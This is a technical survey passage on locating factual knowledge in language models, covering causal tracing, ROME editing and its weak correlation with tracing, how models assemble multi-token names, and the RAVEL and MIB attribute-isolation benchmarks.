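| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio below 1 means the middle tokens had the larger total effect. This happened when Zhang and Nanda kept the original noise and changed only the measure, from probability to logit difference. With swapped subjects, the last entity token had the larger effect on both measures, though by very different margins. Changing the corruption therefore weakens the evidence for the last entity token less than it weakens the evidence for layer 16.

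Part of the gap may be because noise can also destroy information that the two subjects share, such as being a famous building in a European capital, while a swap keeps it. Restoring a vector can therefore recover more after noise than after a swap.

Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from the name movers in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. On clean prompts, these heads give 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "Tom", the two names get similar shares, 26% and 21%. After a swap, the heads attend as sharply as before, but to the other name. Restoring an earlier group of heads that direct this attention fully recovers the answer after a swap, but only about halfway after noise.

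On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible because they give the model familiar inputs, but they don't call the noise results illusory. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the subject in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant instead of adding random noise, and reports more precise localization than with noise.

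### One layer or a window of layers

Zhang and Nanda also tested how much of the peak came from restoring several layers together. They restored each MLP output on its own, added up the effects for neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. When they corrupted the subject with noise and measured the effect in probability, as in the original experiment, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak, at layer 15.

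The joint effect of restoring a window of layers exceeds the sum of their individual effects by 40–75%, which suggests that restoring a layer's output has more effect when its neighbours are clean too. The joint effect would equal the sum if one layer produced the whole effect or if several layers contributed independently. It would be smaller than the sum if any one of several layers could restore the answer alone. The excess fits a fact whose retrieval is spread over several layers and is hard to reconcile with retrieval by a single MLP block.

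The excess could have other sources, though. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 8% and restoring each of five layers independently raises its log-odds by 0.2. Restoring one layer takes the probability to 9.6%, a gain of 1.6 points. Restoring all five takes it to 19.1%, a gain of 11.1 points, which is 1.39 times the 8.0 points that five separate gains add up to. The layers don't interact in this example, and the excess arises only because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

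This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their combinations of measure, corruption method and window size. They propose two others. The layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone, or restoring the whole window may stop its MLPs from adding corrupted outputs. If only layer 14's MLP output is clean, the MLP in layer 15 still receives a mostly corrupted vector and adds a corrupted output. They advise patching single layers first and reading any window result as the effect of the whole window.

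Wide windows can also move the peak. With a ten-layer window, the effect listed for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below, while the effect listed for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the peaks for many facts in GPT-J moved towards the first and last layers when the windows were narrower.

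### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Meng and colleagues had also tested their account by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP block, W, as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v, so that Wk = v. The key is the block's internal activation at the last entity token, and the value is what the block adds to the residual stream there. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key k\* for the Space Needle, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix:

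W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix computed from the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*.

After a ROME edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. On prompts about similar subjects, the old answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When Meng and colleagues varied the edit site, edits worked best on average in the middle layers at the last entity token, which seemed to confirm the tracing result.

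Hase and colleagues checked whether the agreement held for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6 than a fact with a weak trace there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one with windows of five MLP layers. Then they edited each fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

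(P_after(new answer) − P_before(new answer)) / (1 − P_before(new answer))

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, for example at layers 16 to 20, yet editing early layers still changed them. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

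ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably reflects the failure of edits at that one layer. This left little for the tracing effect to predict, which weakens the main comparison. But scores for reworded prompts had more room to vary, and for these the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised that only to 30.3%.

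Inserting a falsehood may also be the wrong task to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and restoring the answer the model gives under noise. They also tried forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the closest match to tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2% more of the variance in rewrite scores, with the maximum in the forcing task.

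Another possible explanation is that facts are so spread out that an edit at any layer changes part of them. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where this should matter least, and the tracing effect added 0.2%. The result also held when they zeroed MLP outputs instead of restoring them, used GPT-2 XL, or measured the trace only at the last entity token.

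Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which vectors carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows which weights can change the answer. A strong enough edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. They write that many layers could store a fact, "and it happens that some do." *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* proposes that an edit succeeds by changing one necessary step of a computation that runs over several layers.

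Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits the idea of overriding. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, and checked which next tokens were most likely after each layer. Before the edit, a token linked to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The edit changed the answer, but the model didn't process the new fact the way it had processed the old one.

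The tracing results may also be too unstable to predict anything about a single fact. Benz and colleagues traced two hand-picked prompts, and the peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" but at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The prompts are identical up to "Tower", so the clean vectors at the name are identical too. The shift must therefore come from the later words or the random noise, not from where the model stores the fact.

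The mismatch is more about layers than tokens. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better on average at the last entity token than at other tokens. They add that nobody had yet tested fact by fact whether tracing predicts the best token to edit.

### Causal tracing on newer models

Most of the evidence above comes from models that are several years old. In newer models, the effect is mostly strongest at the same token but at a different layer, and in some of them the relative contributions of MLP and attention seem to differ too.

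*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last entity token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the same token also had a large effect, and in some of these models it had a larger effect than restoring the MLP outputs.

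The freezing test gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the most important MLP layers removed 84% of the effect of a restored vector, while freezing the most important attention layers removed 8%. Choe and colleagues suggest that information takes other routes when attention is frozen. They then zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last entity token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in most Qwen models, but also in Llama-3.2-3B, so the difference isn't strictly between model families.

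These results may not conflict. Early attention could bring the earlier pieces of a name to its last token. Restoring the attention output would then supply the missing pieces, and zeroing it would keep them out. But a fully restored vector already contains the pieces, so freezing attention afterwards has little effect. If so, attention assembles the name in Qwen, and the MLP blocks still do much of the retrieval.

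The depth of the peak varies considerably. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing, found it at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, far earlier than in GPT-2 XL, where it is in the middle layers. The depth can also depend on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models and found that formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in earlier layers, while worked instances of the same rules peaked in middle layers. For questions with several correct answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found the familiar pattern of early MLP blocks at the subject and middle-layer attention at the final prompt token.

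Most surprisingly, the pattern also appears in models that don't read from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens over several steps and let every token attend to every other. There, "Vie" can draw on "nna", so the last token is no longer the first place where the whole name is available. The strongest effects were still in the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last entity token, though the peaks were weaker and more diffuse than in comparable left-to-right models. Dream may have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5, whose weights it started from, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. Edits also worked best at the last entity token, remained strong at the first token of the name, and failed much more often after the name.

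Researchers differ on whether to trust tracing when choosing layers to edit. *Moir* uses it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to choose layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, but also compared eight candidate ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing partly overlapped with the traced ones, and chose layers by measuring edits directly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats the poor correlation between tracing results and editing success as established, and instead chooses layers using gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's error is to small changes.

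In some settings the choice of layers makes little difference. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3, a model that handles both images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with the traced layers and 94.8% with the last three. The largest gap was on one of two generality scores, where the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9.

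## Names of several tokens and the punctuation after them

Patching "nna" to replace Vienna with another city makes sense only if the model has gathered the whole name at that token. "nna" could also end "Ravenna", so attention has to bring in "Vie" from the previous position. Researchers call this step detokenization.

### How a model assembles a split word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the step in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially to compare each split word with its intact form. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the vector at the split word's last piece and the vector at the intact word. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

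The model is more likely to continue a split word as it would the intact word when the split has a high canonicity score. The most likely next token was the same as after the intact word for 78% of splits in the highest-scoring fifth, compared with 24% in the lowest. The split "ad|vanced" leads to continuations such as "technology", as "advanced" does. After "advance|d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

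To separate attention from the MLP blocks, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits that share one token, where one word assembles well and the other badly. They copied one component's output at the second token from the good split into the bad one, then measured how far the layer-30 vector moved towards the good split's intact word. Its similarity to that word was about 0.43 without a patch and 0.95 in the run on the good split. The table gives the share of this gap that each patch closed.

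| | Pairs sharing the last token | Pairs sharing the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Good split (canonicity) | po\|or (0.91) | fo\|lder (0.94) |
| Bad split (canonicity) | err\|or (0.48) | fo\|od (0.51) |
| Number of pairs | 6,409 | 6,254 |
| Gap closed by layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by the best single MLP | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

"po|or" and "err|or" start with the same vector at the second token, so any difference there must come through attention. Most of it comes through attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). In "fo|lder" and "fo|od", attention carries nearly the same information from "fo", and the difference arises when the MLP combines that information with the second token. The same attention patch closed only 6% of the gap on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the large effect is specific to split words.

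Three attention heads account for most of the transfer. Patching one of them closed 17% of the gap, and patching the other two together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, so testing the heads separately would have understated their combined effect.

Longer words take more layers, and how many depends heavily on the model. This table shows the first layer at which patching the whole vector at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap, for words that differ in their first piece:

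| Model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-J (28 layers) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The middle pieces relay information from the first. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces of five-token words, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 21%. That was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting them one at a time, so the middle pieces partly compensate for one another.

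They suggest that GPT-2 XL is slow because it learns a separate vector for each absolute position, which makes it harder for an attention head to find the token just before the current one. Of the twelve models they tested, all five that learn positions this way were slow, and the six with rotary encoding, which gives attention relative positions, were fast. They did not test this explanation directly.

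GPT-2 XL's slowness in assembling names matters for interpreting causal tracing, which found its strongest whole-vector effect at layer 15 of that model. With noise on the whole name, restoring the last token's vector before the model has assembled the name brings back only the last piece. The depth of the peak may therefore partly reflect how many layers GPT-2 XL takes to assemble a name, as well as where it looks up the fact. The much earlier peak that *Moir* found in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 4, would also fit this explanation.

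The main gap in this evidence is names that the tokenizer always splits, which Busigin and Pinter had to exclude because they have no intact form to compare with. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, patched names of several tokens, but they used invented names. "Dimicillin", for example, joins a made-up stem to the real ending of antibiotics such as ampicillin. They patched its vectors into a prompt where the name's ending was also made up, and measured the probability of the definition that fits "-cillin". In Meditron3, a medical model, the best patch at the last token of the name raised that probability by 17.6 percentage points, at layer 4. The best patch raised it by 8.6 points at the second-to-last token and by 0.4 points at the first.

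This result supports intervening at the last token less strongly than it appears to, because the two names share a stem and patching their first tokens changes almost nothing. The experiment shows that the meaning of the ending gathers at the last token, but it gives little evidence about whether the meaning of the beginning does too.

### Recovering a name from its last token

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, asked how much of a real name the last token's vector contains. They used names from news text, 87% of which had at least two tokens. They fed the vector back into the same model in place of an input word, followed by one trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. (Patchscopes, an earlier method, also turns a single vector into text.)

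Given only a vector from the middle layers, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences and retrained the prompt vector, Phi-2 reproduced only 9%. The last token therefore does not simply store the tokens before it. The model seems to treat names differently from arbitrary text.

Only part of the 65% is evidence of assembly. Phi-2 reproduced 33% of names from the last token's initial vector, before any layer had run. That vector contains nothing from the earlier tokens, so the model must have predicted each name from its ending, unless the name had only one token. Its best score from a middle layer was 64%, so about half of its successes there may not have needed the earlier tokens.

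A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its number of tokens. When recovery failed, the output was often a related name. "Guenther Huber" came back as "Peter Huber", and "Roberto Mancini" as "Carlo Mazzone", another figure from Italian football. "Rangoon" came back as "Yangon", which is the same city but counts as a failure. A patch at the last token of a rare name might therefore transfer what kind of person the name refers to, but not which person.

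Recovery rose to 93% when the model could also see the original text. The vector then only had to indicate which name to copy, so it didn't necessarily hold 93% of the names. Morand and colleagues conclude that models generally don't store the full name at its last token, because they can look back at the earlier tokens when they need them. The researchers could train a single vector to make the model write almost any name, so lack of space doesn't explain this.

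Averaging the vectors of all of a name's tokens recovered more names than using the last token's vector alone, but it made facts harder to read. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's vector into its country's vector. The map worked best on the last token's unaltered vector, with 74% exact matches. This supports the usual practice of patching facts at the last token, although a linear map shows only what an observer can read from a vector, not whether the model uses it.

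### Patching names of unequal length

If some of the information about a name stays at its earlier tokens, an experimenter may want to patch all of the name's tokens. This is awkward when the two names have different numbers of tokens, because each overwritten position needs a corresponding position in the source prompt.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, line the pieces up from the end and overwrite as many as the shorter name has. Suppose a tokenizer splits Vienna into "Vie|nna" and Bucharest into "Bu|cha|rest". The outcome depends on which name is the source:

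| Patch | Vectors at the name afterwards | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bucharest into Vienna, aligned at the end | cha, rest | The patch drops the vector at "Bu" |
| Vienna into Bucharest, aligned at the end | Bu, Vie, nna | The base prompt's "Bu" remains |
| Bucharest into Vienna, last token only | Vie, rest | The patch drops "Bu" and "cha", and "Vie" remains |

At the input layer, the first patch amounts to giving the model the name "charest". A few layers later, the vector at "rest" may already include the necessary information from "Bu", so dropping "Bu" has little effect. If Llama 2 processes real names like artificially split words, this happens by about layer 5. But later tokens still lose anything they would have read directly from "Bu". The second patch includes everything from Vienna, but later tokens can still read a piece of Bucharest. A failed patch therefore means something different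 in each direction, and averaging the two directions hides the difference.

In GPT-2, the copied vectors also carry the wrong position. The vector at "rest" includes the learned vector for position 3, but the patch puts it at position 2.

David and Fomin's own results are a weak test of the rule. They gave models a scrambled week ("the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, ...") and asked which day follows a given one. When they replaced the vectors of the day in the question with those of another day, Gemma-31B always answered with the day that followed the replacement in the prompt's order. But English weekdays are usually single tokens, so the two names probably seldom differed in token length.

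They also found that early patches can succeed at the wrong token. In roughly the first fifth of the network, writing the replacement vector one token away from the day still changed the answer. By 45% of the way through, the patch worked only at the day itself. Success at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the experimenter has aligned the names correctly.

Most researchers avoid the problem by selecting which names they test. *Slot Machines* (2026) uses a pool of 20 one-token names. Mo and colleagues kept only sets of prompts with identical token counts and also required the real name to have a measurable effect, which left 56 of their 653 drugs. But tokenizers tend to keep common names whole, and Morand and colleagues could recover common names best from a single vector. A study restricted to short names therefore leaves out the cases where the last token is most likely to be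 insufficient.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* keeps prompts of unequal length and aligns them by matching fixed markers in the template, such as section headings, and spacing the positions between them proportionally. This works for long passages but is crude within a name. Mapping a three-token name onto a two-token name puts the middle token at position 1.5, so it has to share a position with one of its neighbours.

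### Full stops and question marks

Information about a name can also end up in the tokens after it. A full stop comes after everything else in its sentence, so attention can move information from the whole sentence to it. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found that language models summarize sentiment at punctuation such as commas, and Marks and Tegmark found that punctuation also holds information about whether a statement is true. A network trained to choose where to intervene sometimes picks syntax tokens outside the name.

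Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models depend on these tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. To test whether the punctuation was necessary, they set the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero after one layer. To test whether it was sufficient, they zeroed the vectors at all the other tokens instead.

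| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 (the last five) | 7 to 11 |
| DeepSeek | First and last | First |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result is less striking because the question mark ends the prompt. The model probably answers from that position, and if so, its architecture means the last layers need little from other positions. When the punctuation marks were tested separately, the question mark alone was enough in each of the last five layers, while the full stops alone were enough only in layer 7.

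The full stops mattered earlier, in layers 0 to 4, where zeroing them lowered accuracy. Even this result is hard to interpret, because at layer 4 GPT-2 did well when the question mark was the only token left but badly when only the full stops were missing. Restoring more of the other words lowered its accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other words "dilute" the question mark. Alternatively, zeroed vectors may be so unlike the model's normal activations that neither test measures what the full stops usually do.

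Their interchange intervention replaces a vector with one from another sentence instead of with zeros. They replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the answer matched the sentence the new vector came from about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping only the vectors at the sentence's words stopped working at about layer 4, which would happen if attention had moved the information to the full stop by then.

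### Entities and whole sentences

The swap from Dave to Ben moves a name and a property together, so it shows that the full stop can carry a statement about Ben, but not that it carries Ben as an entity that the model could use to answer a different question. The results on sentiment and truth also concern whole statements. In "Vienna is in the country of", no punctuation comes between the name and the answer, so a patch at "nna" can't be missing information stored at a full stop. It could miss such information in a longer prompt, where Vienna is named in one sentence and the question about it comes in the next.

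McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, come closer to separating the entity from the sentence. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" from the vector at its full stop. Reconstruction was perfect at all five layers they tried in each of seven models. They could also edit the vector to change one noun in the decoder's output and leave the rest the same. The vector therefore contains the individual nouns and their order. But the decoder is a separate network, so these results don't show that the language model uses this information.

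McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS-20b while it performed tasks such as rewriting a sentence in the passive. When they changed which word was present, editing only that word's token worked almost as well as also editing the later tokens. Editing only the word's token worked much less well when they changed its role, for example by making "polite" describe the economists instead of the tourists. They conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity mostly at its own token and spreads the sentence's structure over many tokens. All the words were single tokens. The edits covered every layer, so attention may have carried the new identity from the edited token to later ones.

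David and Fomin saw a similar division in Gemma-31B. After the model read the scrambled week, the vectors at the day's own token still reflected the normal order, while those at the end of the sentence reflected the new one. Reading only the day's token would have wrongly suggested that Gemma did not use the new order to answer.

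## Swapping one attribute at an entity's last token

Replacing the whole vector at "nna", the last token of "Vienna", changes the city's language along with its country. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the harder task of changing one attribute without changing the others, for example making the model place Vienna in Japan while still giving German as its language. Two later benchmarks have adopted this task and also intervene at the entity's last token.

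### Five kinds of entity

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, continent, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, workplace, gender bias |

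Some prompts are plain sentences, some look like database records, and some begin with worked examples. A source prompt can also be a Wikipedia sentence that isn't a query, such as "Tokyo is a large city". Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, on 2,800 of the entities. They chose entities and prompts for which the model's average accuracy was at least 94% for every entity type.

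They split the data in two ways. The Entity split tests on names absent from training. The Context split keeps the same names but uses new prompt templates, so a method could do well by memorising the names. A linear probe at layer 7 identified the country for nearly every city on the Context split, but for only 78% of cities on the Entity split. For the past tense of verbs, its accuracy was close to 100% on the Context split and 0% on the Entity split.

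### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Three scores measure how well an intervention isolates an attribute such as the country:

Cause = share of swaps, on prompts about the country, after which the model gives the source city's country

Iso = share of swaps, on prompts about another attribute, after which the model keeps the base city's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

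Suppose an experimenter tests a country subspace on ten prompts about each of three attributes, and the two cities in every swap differ in all three.

| Intervention | Country becomes the source's | Language stays | Continent stays | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the country subspace | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Do nothing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
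| Turn one city fully into the other | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Iso for the subspace is 0.6, the average of 0.4 and 0.8. Doing nothing and changing the city completely both give a Disentangle score of 0.5, so a score only slightly above 0.5 means almost no success.

A perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. Vienna can't be moved to Japan and stay in Europe, because a city's country determines its continent. If the model infers the continent from the country, no intervention on its representation of the country can leave the continent unchanged. Time zones pose a similar problem, since answers such as "Asia/Tokyo" usually begin with the continent. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable and count evidence of this as a finding about the model.

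### Why the search covered only one token

Huang and colleagues searched the residual stream at the last entity token after each of the 32 layers. They expected this token to gather information about the entity, as the causal tracing work suggests. They chose the residual stream because everything the attention and MLP blocks contribute passes through it.

The second argument covers only what passes through "nna". A later token can also draw on "Vie" directly, and a patch at "nna" doesn't change what it gets that way. Huang and colleagues call their choice a simplification to establish baseline results, and they expect the best methods to use other tokens too, such as the rest of the name. They also list as a limitation that attributes can be distributed across several tokens or layers.

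The search over layers may also have covered fewer than 32 sites. The main text describes testing every layer and reporting the best score, but an appendix lists layer 16 as the site for cities and layer 7 for everything else.

### What the scores consist of

DAS trains a subspace to raise Cause alone. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which also penalises changes to the other attributes:

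loss = Cause loss + average Iso loss over the other attributes

The results in the table are in per cent. The paper reports a Disentangle score for each method, and the Cause and Iso scores are averages of its separate figures for the five entity types.

| Method | Entity: Cause | Entity: Iso | Entity: Disentangle | Context: Cause | Context: Iso | Context: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
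| Whole-vector swap | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS has the best overall score because it changes an entity's other attributes less. On unseen entities, it was worse at changing the target attribute, succeeding only about a third of the time, compared with almost half for ordinary DAS. It had almost no effect on verbs, giving an unseen verb the source's past tense in 1.2% of cases and getting a Disentangle score of 49.5%. Most of its advantage on the Entity split comes from cities, where it scored 73.4% and DAS scored 62.1%.

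Choosing the size of the subspace involves the same trade-off, since swapping more directions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Multi-task DAS could achieve high Disentangle scores with about 4% of the vector's dimensions.

The whole-vector swap scored below 50%, which would be impossible if it cleanly changed the entity. Because this swap is the same for every target attribute, its average Cause and Iso scores can be added. They total 81% on the Entity split, so at least 19% of the answers matched neither the base entity nor the source entity. A few of these will be ordinary model errors. The rest resemble the hybrid answers that a split code produces, such as "Hungary" when an experimenter patches half of Lisbon's representation into Vienna's, but they could also arise because attention had copied some information about the base entity to later positions before the patch.

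### From layer 8 to layer 16

The scores also depend on depth. The subspaces that multi-task DAS found for country in early layers did not carry over to unseen cities, so Cause was low there. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 onward. Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where Disentangle peaked. Swapping the country therefore spoiled about half of the answers about other attributes at layer 8, but only about a fifth at layer 16.

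Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates a city's attributes as it processes the name. The results for ordinary DAS at layer 16 count against a less interesting explanation, which is that attention has already copied the language and continent elsewhere by that layer, so no patch at the name can change them. When ordinary DAS swapped the country there, the other attributes stayed intact only 30% of the time, so a patch at the name could still change most of them.

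### Three explanations for a low score

A method could score 55% on a city's country for several reasons. The model may not represent the country separately from the language, or it may do so in a subspace the method missed. Part of the information may also lie outside the site, at "Vie" or in another layer. The Disentangle score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but some of the detailed results can.

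Huang and colleagues found it hard to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of the five supervised methods they tried. Language and continent were easier to separate. Because the methods use different training objectives, their agreement suggests that the model itself entangles these attributes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because all five methods intervened at the same token and were trained on the same cities, and in most of those cities the country determines the language.

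Weak methods account for some low scores. One of the five methods finds the directions from which a linear classifier can predict an attribute, and swaps those. It scored 48.8% on the Entity split, more than 11 points below multi-task DAS on the same model and token. Nobody knows how far multi-task DAS itself falls short of the best possible subspace.

An experimenter can test whether information is missing from the site by looking at the Cause score alone, ideally for a swap that replaces much of the vector. Ordinary DAS gave unseen verbs the source's past tense 92% of the time but preserved only 12% of the other attributes. The last token of a verb therefore carries enough information to determine its past tense, but that information is hard to isolate.

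Nobel laureates show the opposite pattern. No method gave an unseen laureate the source's birth year more than 2.3% of the time. One method used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and it usually scored best when it swapped many of them. These are its Cause scores on unseen laureates:

| Attribute | Gender | Field | Country of birth | Award year | Birth year |
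|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's value appeared | 81.0% | 78.3% | 70.0% | 22.7% | 2.3% |

The birth-year swaps also changed 69% of the answers about other attributes, so they were large enough to affect the model's output. A plausible explanation is that the last token of a long name encodes what kind of person the name refers to but not which person, as the name-recovery results of Morand and colleagues also suggest. A representation that mixes two physicists would still give "Physics" but probably the wrong birth year. Gender and field also have few possible values, so some of the successful swaps of those attributes are coincidences. The other possibility is that layer 7 is too early. Llama 2 7B assembles four-token words by about layer 5, but a full name can be longer than four tokens.

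An average score can also hide the fact that a method works only for some entities. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B, and only 14.3% of swaps on held-out data gave the predicted result. They then grouped the cities by which swaps worked. Swaps succeeded about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but rarely between cities with different languages. Swapping London's language for Sydney's should leave the answer as "English", so a patch that does nothing would pass that test. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves a few language clusters but doesn't represent language in general.

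### Two token positions in MIB

The MIB benchmark tests three of RAVEL's city attributes in two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues patched both the last entity token and the final prompt token, and kept the better result at each layer. Half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute and half about another one, so the accuracy is much like RAVEL's Disentangle score.

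As a baseline for these accuracies, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, repeated the test with random subspaces. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy at its best layer.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
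| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

Swapping a random subspace probably changes few answers, and an unchanged answer counts as a success whenever the prompt asks about another attribute. It also counts when the two cities share a value, which happens often for continent because there are only six. The 64% that DAS reached for the country in Llama is 13 points above the random subspace's score. DAS does isolate something, since it beat the random subspace on every attribute in both models.

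Muratore and Mathis also tested their own method, which trains a subspace on the model's answers instead of the correct ones. At its best layer, it beat the random subspace on all three attributes in both models but trailed DAS by 1 to 7 points. One likely reason it trailed DAS is that the model's probabilities over the possible answers did not reliably favor the correct one on this task. On questions about the continent, the option with the highest probability was correct for only 43.8% of prompts.

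Mueller and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for the country in Gemma-2 2B depend on the source prompt. When the source prompt asked about an attribute, DAS reached high accuracy at layers 18 and 19. The whole-vector swap did badly at the final prompt token in later layers, because the vector there largely encodes the answer to the source prompt's question. For example, patching from "People in Tokyo speak" into a question about Vienna's country might well produce "Japanese".

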